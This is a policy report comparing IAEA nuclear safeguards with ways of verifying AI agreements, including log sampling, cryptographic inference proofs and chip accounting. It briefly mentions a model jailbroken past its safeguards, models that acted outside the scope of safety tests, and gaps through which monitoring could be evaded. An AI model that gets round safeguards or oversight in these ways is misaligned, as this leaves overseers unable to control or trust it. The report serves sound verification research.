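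Inspectors can't check everything, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has defined a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary also set goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that this much is missing.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to turn it into weapon parts | Detection goal |
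|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | Days to weeks | One month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Three to 12 months | One year |

Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics consider the quantities too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, which would make the plutonium figure 1 kg.

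Inspectors use an agreed quantity of material to work out how much they need to check. Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A thief would have to empty four of them to get the agreed 8 kg. If inspectors choose 88 containers at random and measure them, they have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. With only 11 containers, the chance is 20%. The agency has used 90% and 20% as its "high" and "low" detection levels.

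### When the measurement error is larger than a bomb

Sealed containers are the easy case. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, so operators have to measure liquids and powders spread through tanks and pipes. They then calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,400 kg. It should have 600 kg left, but its operators measure only 560 kg. By the agency's definition, the missing 40 kg is enough for five bombs. But if the typical measurement error is 1% of the plutonium passing through, or 75 kg, a plant that diverted nothing would show a gap at least this large in about three years out of ten.

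Suppose the agency accepts a false alarm in 5% of years. It must then ignore any gap smaller than 1.645 times the typical error, or 123 kg. To catch a real loss 95% of the time, the loss has to exceed that threshold by the same amount again. The smallest loss that the accounts can reliably reveal is therefore

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the error as a fraction and A is the year's throughput. Here E is 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,500, or about 247 kg, which is 31 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of MIT calculated almost the same figure, 246 kg, for Japan's Rokkasho plant in 1990, as Lyman (2005) recounts in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* If somebody stole 8 kg from such a plant, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. Taking stock every month would reduce E to about 21 kg if the percentage error stayed the same, but a patient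 thief could take a little each month.

Real plants have had gaps of this kind. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained total reached about 69 kg by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck to the equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open its sealed workstations and measure the powder. According to Lyman, the operator resisted until an American advocacy group made the problem public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. By late 1996 it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium for months before anyone noticed in 2005. The plant's plutonium accounts gave the first warning, after several safety instruments had failed to show the leak.

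As far as is known, nobody had stolen anything in these cases, but the cases show why inspectors also need seals and cameras, which can reveal a removal too small to show up in the accounts.

### How Iraq passed its inspections

Under a safeguards agreement, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and they uncovered a secret program that had cost billions of dollars. Iraq had been enriching uranium with huge magnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and most experts thought obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings inspectors had not been visiting.

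Iraq obstructed the inspectors despite their new rights. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as a team photographed trucks carrying away the magnet equipment. In September, officials held another team in a Baghdad parking lot for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about the weapons program.

Iraq's declaration was mostly correct about the material it covered, but incomplete. The old inspection system was designed to catch a country taking material from a declared plant, and Iraq had set up a separate, undeclared program to make a bomb. In 1990, it also began planning to seize its declared reactor fuel and make a weapon from it before inspectors could react.

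The North Korean case soon showed how inspectors could find an incomplete declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the agency's samples suggested that it had done so several times. Inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites, which American satellite photographs had helped identify. North Korea refused, and the agency could not force it to explain the discrepancy.

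### What the Additional Protocol added

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform program to check whether countries' declarations were complete as well as correct. Inspectors could take some measures under existing agreements, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium in places they already visited. Other measures needed new legal consent from each country, and in 1997 these became the Model Additional Protocol.

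A country that accepts the protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit more places to check these declarations, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a site may need to give only two hours' notice to enter another building there. They can also take samples in the additional places. Traces of enriched uranium are hard to remove completely, so a sample wiped from a surface may reveal work that stopped long before.

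With both agreements in force, the agency can conclude that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999. The IAEA still promises only "credible assurances", and according to Lyman, its head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would find every hidden site.

### Iran shuts the door

Iran applied the protocol provisionally under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the deal. It still had to accept ordinary inspections. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in.

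Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to any of the bombed sites. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA stopped all its fieldwork in Iran in February, the month a second war began (IAEA, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran cites security concerns.

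Before the 2025 bombing, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month, but by mid-November 2026 Iran had kept inspectors away from the bombed sites for 17 months.

The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. Inspectors have still not regained access to the sites. In the essay *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage notes that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the agency's main findings about it. Inspectors could establish many of the facts, but governments still disagreed about what to do.

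### Does AI resemble plutonium?

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that the two technologies were too different. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can count | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and computing power, but not dangerous abilities |
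| Whether it can be copied | No | Chips cannot, but a trained model can |
| Sites that matter | Nuclear plants, mines and any hidden sites | A few huge data centers and a growing number of smaller ones |
| How fast methods change | Slowly; the figure for plutonium was 8 kg in both 2001 and 2022 | Quickly; the computing power needed for a given ability may fall sixfold a year |
| Civilian and military work | Partly separable by enrichment level and type of plant | Often the same model on the same chips |

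The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is probably that models can be copied. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a plant with 8 kg less, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing. Material accounting could therefore work for chips but not for models.

The lack of a stable unit of measurement is almost as serious. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, while AI abilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. PRCP (2024), a Prague research center, warned that a "significant quantity" of computing power would keep changing. If bomb designs had improved sixfold a year, the 8 kg of plutonium needed for one bomb would have fallen to 37 grams after three years, and inspectors would have had to start again with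 much finer instruments.

Analysts disagree about how easily AI chips can be monitored. Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that no AI input is as easy to control as plutonium, and point to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch supplier, ASML. Both views may be right, since a monitor could follow most advanced chips from the factory and still lose track of a few thousand.

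Brundage expects that inspectors could track the ten largest data centers but would find it much harder to track the top 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that nobody could rule out a well-concealed data center as powerful as 10,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A country could, as Iraq did, be honest about every site inspectors visited and do the forbidden work elsewhere.

The line between civilian and military nuclear work is less clear than people often assume. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence* argues that governments had to negotiate it. They also left gaps. For example, a country may take uranium out of safeguards to fuel a military submarine, provided it makes an arrangement with the agency. Governments could draw a similar line for AI, but exempting military data centers would leave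 a much larger gap, since the same chips could train a model for any purpose.

Baker (2023) defends the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. In both fields, inspectors must check companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-funded cheats, and track items with both peaceful and dangerous uses across a whole country. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) adds that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps identify methods that won't work for AI. On this view, the lesson from Iraq would apply to AI even if chips had nothing in common with plutonium, because it depends on how governments behave.

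### What companies could supply, and what takes a government

Nuclear safeguards depend heavily on records that plant operators keep. Madden, who evaluates safeguards at the IAEA, writes in *Viewpoint* that operators can also make inspectors' work easier by planning for it when they design a plant. AI companies could similarly list their chips in a common format, keep tamper-evident logs of large training runs, and leave room in new data centers for meters and seals.

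To see which nuclear methods might suit AI, Krawec (2026) examined 24 of the agency's tools in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and discussed three in detail:

- **A database of public information**, such as news reports, research papers and shipping records, is the most feasible. Independent researchers could build one without permission from any company or government.
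- **Voluntary reporting** by companies is moderately feasible, and it has already begun with the documents that developers publish alongside new models.
- **Full hardware inventories** are the least feasible for now, because they need an authority with the legal power to demand them.

Krawec attributes much of the agency's success to comparing information from different sources. Inspectors for an AI agreement could use company records in the same way, comparing a chip inventory with the manufacturer's sales records and a data center's electricity use. A false inventory would have to match both to go undetected.

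But a company can make commitments only for itself. Anthropic could show inspectors all its data centers, but it could not let them into anyone else's building, give them customs records, or make commitments for the armed forces. A company can also withdraw access it granted voluntarily, as Anthropic could with METR's. A government can require every company in the country to admit inspectors and can make false declarations a crime. A government can still shut inspectors out, as Iran has, but it then breaks a legal duty, and other governments can respond.

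The way the IAEA divided its reforms in 1993 would also suit AI. Companies and reviewers could start immediately with measures that need only the company's permission, such as common records and trial inspections. Visits to undeclared data centers and any duty to declare every large stock of chips in a country would need a government's consent.

As recognized nuclear-weapon states, the United States and China accept IAEA safeguards only at plants that the agency selects from lists they provide. The agency's findings for them therefore cover only "selected facilities", as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. The IAEA has never had to establish that either country had declared everything. An AI agreement that relied on complete declarations would require both countries to accept more from its inspectors than they have ever accepted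 from the IAEA.

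## Can governments check each other's AI companies without taking their secrets?

Existing prototypes could let a government check some claims about a foreign AI company without seeing its model weights. They work only for computations the company has declared, and finding undeclared ones is much harder. Shih and colleagues, whose paper the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, discuss three complementary approaches: oversight (questioning people), technical proof (checking computations), and infrastructure monitoring (watching machines).

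| Approach | Example | What the checker learns | What can stay secret | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors read records and interview staff | How the company works, often in more detail than the rule requires | Model weights and training data | Routine in banks and nuclear plants, but untried between rivals in AI |
| Proof | A checker re-runs sampled jobs, or receives a cryptographic proof | Whether a particular model produced a particular output | Model weights | Prototypes |
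| Infrastructure | Inspectors count chips and meter electricity | Where the chips are and how busy they are | Weights, code and data | Counting is simple; telling kinds of work apart is early research |

### From a goal to a claim

To make a goal such as "keep dangerous AI under control" checkable, negotiators have to turn it into a rule, and then into a claim that evidence could disprove. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives examples of such rules. One would require every AI system to be on an approved list before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. Getting on the list could require passing a standard set of tests.

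A checkable claim under this rule might be "From 1 to 31 March, the chips in this data center ran only models on the list." It specifies a place, a period and a set of models, and running a single unlisted model would disprove it.

Much of the checking is the same for any rule. The checker has to establish which model, code and data the company used, and can then run the tests that the agreement requires. But confirming that a company follows a rule does not show that the rule is adequate. If the tests for the approved list miss a dangerous ability, a company can comply fully and still run a dangerous model.

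### Questioning people and reading records

Suppose American inspectors want to check the March claim at a Chinese company, while Chinese inspectors do the same at an American one. A visit could go like this:

1. The company declares which models it used in March and preserves its work records for the month.
2. The inspectors choose which teams and days to examine, without telling the company in advance.
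3. They search the records for signs of an unlisted model.
4. They interview engineers separately and compare the answers with the records.
5. They look at the machines and check that the equipment matches the declaration.
6. They tell their government whether the claim held up and which questions remain open, but leave out technical details.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much of this, including inspectors who work alongside a company's staff. It also suggests that the company's own AI agents, or outside ones that the inspectors trust, could search the records for possible violations. This would save a lot of time, but inspectors would still have to check whatever the agents flagged. If an agent read a million documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent documents to examine. The two sides would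 also have to agree on which agent to use. A Chinese company would be unlikely to let Claude read its files, and American inspectors would have little reason to trust an agent the company had built.

Oversight is the most mature of the three approaches because it needs no new technology, and embedded evaluators already do some of this work at Anthropic. It also exposes the most confidential information. Inspectors don't need to see model weights, but an engineer explaining a team's past work may reveal a training method more valuable than anything in the declaration, and the inspectors will still know it after the inspection ends.

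Interviews also work only if people can answer honestly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protections among the tools of verification, alongside software and hardware, because employees can confirm or contradict what their employers claim. Employees probably won't contradict an official declaration if they expect to be punished for it. A government could promise not to punish anyone, but foreign inspectors would have trouble checking that promise too.

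### Re-running a sample

Technical proof depends less on witnesses. The simplest method is to repeat some of a company's computations and check whether the results match. This is easiest for inference (running a finished model to get answers) because a single answer takes seconds to repeat.

1. The company logs every job, including the model, the input, the output and the settings.
2. At regular intervals it gives the checker a digital fingerprint of the log. This is a short code calculated from the log's contents. The checker cannot read the log from the code, but if the company changes the log later, the code will no longer match.
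3. The checker then picks jobs at random.
4. The company sends those jobs and the listed model to a secure data center that both governments have inspected.
5. The center repeats each job and compares the new output with the logged one.
6. The checker learns only whether they match.

Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides would verify and that would run computations without revealing the private data. As Lawfare explains, one party runs agreed code on its own secret data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. Cankaya describes a similar system of records and random checks for rival states, designed so that companies could add it to existing data centers. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

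Repeating a job exactly is hard because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and still gets 100 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips perform enormous numbers of additions, and the order can depend on how the software divides up the work. Two runs of the same job can therefore produce slightly different results, and eventually different words, even when the company is honest.

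Auditors have usually dealt with apparent randomness in models' outputs by accepting approximate matches, which are weaker evidence. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the outputs of two widely used programs for running models vary with the conditions of the run, but the same conditions give the same output. If the company also records those conditions, a checker can demand an exact match.

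### What 300 checks can find

The checker does not have to repeat everything. Suppose 1% of the logged jobs break a rule, and the checker picks 300 at random. Each job has a 99% chance of being innocent, so the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The size of the log hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The same 300 checks work about equally well for 100,000 jobs and for 100 million. But rarer violations require many more checks:

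| Share of logged jobs that break the rule | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The table assumes that checks catch every violation and never flag an honest company. The second assumption matters more. If an approximate comparison wrongly rejected 1% of honest jobs, an honest company would have a 95% chance of failing at least one check, and its results would look just like those of a company that broke the rule in 1% of jobs. Exact matching is valuable mainly because it could remove most of these false alarms.

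The checker also has to decide what counts as a job. A forbidden training run might be one entry among millions of short conversations, so a random sample of entries would almost certainly miss it. The checker should instead sample chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). If the run used 1% of all logged chip-hours, checking 300 at random would give the same 95% chance of finding it.

None of these figures covers work that the company never logged. Suppose a company runs a million jobs, logs the 900,000 permitted ones and leaves out the 100,000 forbidden ones. A checker would find no violations in the log, whether it examined 300 jobs or all 900,000. Sampling can show that a log is probably accurate, but only evidence from outside the log can show that it is complete. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where their checks of declared material had missed a secret weapons program.

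### Proving which model answered

Re-running a job means that a copy of the model has to leave the company's own data center. A cryptographic proof avoids this. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve, which proves that one particular model produced one particular answer. It works in four steps:

1. The company calculates a commitment from the model's weights. Like the fingerprint of a log, it ties the company to those exact weights without revealing them.
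2. The model answers a prompt.
3. A program called a prover produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights lead from that prompt to that answer.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the answer can check the proof with a second program, called a verifier.

This is a zero-knowledge proof, so the checker learns that the statement is true but nothing else about the weights. If an evaluator had tested the committed model, customers could use the same method to check that the company was still running it.

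*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic and its academic and industry partners tried FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment took about 39 minutes to prepare and then covered roughly 16 million requests. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took a verifier 17 seconds to check.

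The main drawback is the chip time required. Proving an answer took about 72 times as much chip time as producing it, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested. The method is improving quickly, though. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, citing work from 2024.

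Proving an answer takes 72 times as much chip time as giving an ordinary one, so proving every answer would be impractical for a company, but a verifier could ask for proofs of a random sample. Proving 300 answers would take about as much chip time as giving 21,600 ordinary ones, which is very little for a service with millions of users. Checking those 300 proofs would take the verifier about an hour and a half.

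*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a description of the prototype as "intermediate progress", which seems fair. Pogorelec explains that the system exists in three forms: the research paper, a protocol that the team proved correct with the proof checker Lean, and the software that runs. Anthropic does not guarantee that all three match, so people still have to compare them. A proof also shows only which model gave an answer, not whether that model is safe or what the company's other chips were doing at the time.

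Some modern processors can also produce a signed statement that they have loaded a particular model and that nobody has altered the code, an approach called confidential computing. *AViD Workshop 2026*, the research group FAR.AI's account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that the checker has to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its secret keys. It adds that the method offers limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip and is not yet practical for the largest models. Trust in the designer would be a particular problem between rivals, because Chinese officials would have to rely on signatures from Nvidia's chips and American officials on signatures from Huawei's.

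### Counting chips and watching data centers

Because chips are physical objects, they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Monitoring them could show whether a company's log is complete:

1. Chip makers report how many chips they sold and to whom.
2. Companies declare where those chips are, and inspectors count them.
3. Meters record how much electricity each data center uses.
4. The checker works out how many chip-hours were available and subtracts those in the log.
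5. The company explains any difference.

A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the log accounts for 6.5 million of them, and the company shows that chips were idle for another 500,000. That leaves 200,000 chip-hours, or 2.8%, unexplained. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that is enough time for 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

How much the unexplained hours matter depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If the limit is 10^26 operations, they amount to less than 1% of it. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, 4.6 × 10^23 operations would be enough after three years, and the unexplained hours could hide the whole training run. Inspectors at plutonium reprocessing plants face a similar problem, because an accounting error that is harmless at first can grow larger than the amount they are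 trying to detect.

Inspectors would also like to know what kind of work the chips are doing. Training and inference tend to use electricity in different patterns, and FAR.AI's account describes early research on using power measurements to tell types of work apart. The results are coarse and noisy, but rough measurements are less likely to reveal commercial secrets to a rival. According to the account, measurements taken from outside are also harder to manipulate, in some respects, than reports from hardware inside a data center that the other side controls.

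At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another possible method, which uses the chips' memory. In a simple version, the checker would put random data in all the memory not needed for declared work, then ask questions about that data. A chip that still held the data could answer quickly, and would have had no room for an undeclared model. Methods like this might not require companies to replace their hardware.

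Monitoring infrastructure reveals little about how a model works, but it shows where a country keeps its computing power and how heavily it uses it, both of which would interest military planners. Governments already know part of this. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and intelligence services to show the broad outlines of another country's investment in chips and power supplies, but not which computations the chips perform, which a government can learn only if the other country cooperates.

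### How soon could this work?

Harack and colleagues at Oxford seem to disagree with MIRI researchers about how soon governments could verify limits on AI computing. In July 2025, the Oxford group thought it would take years of work before governments could verify rules on what data centers compute. MIRI's draft treaty from that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would enforce its limits on training by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them. The MIRI researchers believed that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, though advances in AI could weaken it and the political will did not yet exist.

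The two groups are partly answering different questions. Harack and colleagues want data centers to keep working, including for intelligence agencies and armed forces, while inspectors check compliance with detailed rules without learning secrets. They also deliberately make the problem harder by assuming that developers can train large models across many small data centers and that algorithms improve quickly. MIRI mainly wants to prevent one outcome and would accept much more disruption to do so.

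David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification &amp; how it differs from Plan A*, suggests a way to combine the two views. David, who is not an expert, thinks that governments wanting to pause training now would most likely have to switch data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would then let the data centers turn back on. If so, governments could have an agreement without these tools, but it would be more disruptive. A government is much less likely to accept a treaty that switches off services that millions of people use.

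As a middle course, governments could stop training and allow monitored chips to run only approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that the plan AI 2040 recommends starting this way and adding verified training later. Checking inference is arguably easier than checking training, and prototypes exist, but checking training would let companies continue training within agreed limits. Lui warns against staking most technical and political effort on checking inference, but doesn't oppose work on it.

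That warning is sensible, because a tool that can only confirm a complete halt is of little use to governments that want to pace AI development rather than pause it. The boundary between running a model and training it is also blurred, since a model in reinforcement learning produces many answers and then learns from them. Two research groups mentioned in FAR.AI's account are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computation used in training, but this work is less advanced than FlashProve.

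The methods are least promising for weapons. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, partly because the weapons are mobile and no army wants a rival to examine them. They think an agreement to pool resources for a shared international project could be verified today, and one on detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems might be verifiable after five years.

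### What would still escape the checks?

Undeclared sites remain the most serious gap, because inspectors can examine a log, a chip or an employee only if they know where to look. Sales records and electricity data can narrow the search but cannot rule out such sites.

This gap widens every year because smaller sites begin to matter as computing needs fall. Anthropic (2026), in its proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, suggests that thresholds based on ability may eventually make sense. Such thresholds would stay relevant for longer but would be harder to check. An inspector can count chips without access to a model, but to measure an ability they must test the model itself, which the company first has to make available.

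Most of these controls do not work on open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run and modify the model on chips that no agreement covers. Inspectors could still check the developer's tests before the weights are released, so the most useful rules for these models apply before then.

Military systems raise a political problem as well as a technical one. An article from Tsinghua CISS observes that China and the United States are unlikely to be open with each other soon about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities, because these are so sensitive. If an agreement exempts military data centers, each side will wonder what the other is doing there, but including them will make both sides worry about spies.

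That worry extends to civilian sites, because a monitoring device can also be used to spy. FAR.AI's account suggests open designs for sensors, which both sides could inspect for hidden functions, and cheaper mathematical checks on the software. Each government could also build devices in batches and let the other choose at random which to install and which to take apart. Inspectors are harder to check than devices. An agreement could limit where they go and what they take away, but they will probably learn something from any visit thorough enough to be convincing.

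### What could companies build now?

Companies could start with the methods that need only their own consent. A developer could deposit fingerprints of its logs with an outside reviewer and let the reviewer re-run 300 random jobs each month. It could also offer proofs for a small share of its model's answers. Both would be useful even without a treaty, because they could help the company detect whether an intruder or a dishonest employee had replaced or altered its model. Hardware tests could begin in one small data center, with a separate team trying to defeat the meters and publishing how often it succeeded. An agreement would then at least start with known error rates.

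Some of this work could involve both countries from the start. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which kinds of research carry the least risk of spreading dangerous abilities or secrets, and concluded that verification may be suitable for cooperation. FlashProve would be a good candidate because its code is public, it runs on a model that anyone can download, and Chinese researchers could look for mistakes without asking Anthropic for anything. Dong, at Tsinghua, has already argued that cryptography can prove facts about a model to outsiders without revealing its weights or data. A joint test would give each government its own experts to consult, as the seismic stations in Kazakhstan did.

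Other parts need governments from the start, such as compulsory chip declarations, access to sites whose owners object, and rules for military data centers. The shared center for re-running jobs also needs both governments, since neither would trust a center that the other had equipped alone. If 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, a company can offer its own account of them, but only governments can agree in advance on how many unexplained hours justify a visit.

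## Would China and other governments accept the same standards?

Chinese companies have already accepted much of what Western companies promised in Seoul, but they did so in a Chinese document backed by a Chinese ministry. That document leaves out the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Other governments may also copy the parts of shared standards they find useful into their own texts and drop the parts that would restrict them.

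### What have Chinese companies promised?

Z.AI was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The organizers had approached others beforehand, so Singer does not take their absence as a sign of a lack of interest. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments from China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
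|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team models for severe threats | Much the same |
| Organization | Make named people responsible for safety | Set up a safety team or similar structure |
| Openness | Report what models can and cannot do; publish a safety framework | Report what models can and cannot do |
| Limits | Set a level of intolerable risk, and do not develop or deploy a model above it | Nothing equivalent |
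| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Wider duties to protect data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | No separate clause | Take suitable safety measures |
| Wider benefits | Use AI on global problems | Much the same |

Singer suggests that Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and was wary of looking heavy-handed after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Red lines might have given that impression.

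The Seoul signature has not led to much either. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies in 2025, and neither Z.AI nor any other Chinese company was among them.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that sets two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks an unacceptable risk. The laboratory then tested leading models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, but none had crossed the yellow lines for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. An American safety framework works in much the same way, so the two countries' specialists could probably agree on a format. However, the Chinese framework does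 not bind Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Chinese companies have binding duties, mostly about their models' output. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* in 2024. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

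These rules are more exact than anything in California's SB 53, and they show that Chinese developers can work to a common numerical standard. But the pass marks would make little sense for the most serious dangers, because even one useful answer about making a pathogen may be too many, while 100 offensive answers in 1,000 are a nuisance. The second version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, covers loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance and sets no pass mark for either.

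### What do they publish?

Chinese developers publish far fewer safety results than American ones. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 of 857 Chinese releases. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation, and none had published one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Results can also come late. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and described safety tests of it in *Nature* that September.

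Anthropic also cites US government tests in which an updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the testers work for a rival government, so a Chinese official would be suspicious of the figures. But R1's weights are public, so the official could have the test repeated in Beijing.

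American and Chinese AI companies differ mainly in what they make public. American developers publish long documents about models that outsiders cannot download, while Chinese developers publish the models and say little about them. A shared standard could credit both kinds of openness, though neither reveals much about models a company has not released. Unreleased models can cause problems in China too. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests this summer. An incident form written for American companies would also have suited the Moonshot case.

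### What did Washington and Beijing agree in 2026?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI. Before the first session, the American side floated the idea of asking American and Chinese developers to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The center, a left-leaning Washington think tank, thought this was far too little after the summer's incidents.

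Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer for trade talks in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Using the trade teams has advantages, since they were already in their eighth round of talks and both report to their presidents. But they also negotiate tariffs, so a quarrel over trade could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

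The summit in Washington that week produced two written commitments that appear in both governments' accounts: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and the incident channel. The White House said the leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua, China's state news agency, continued to write "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it set up.

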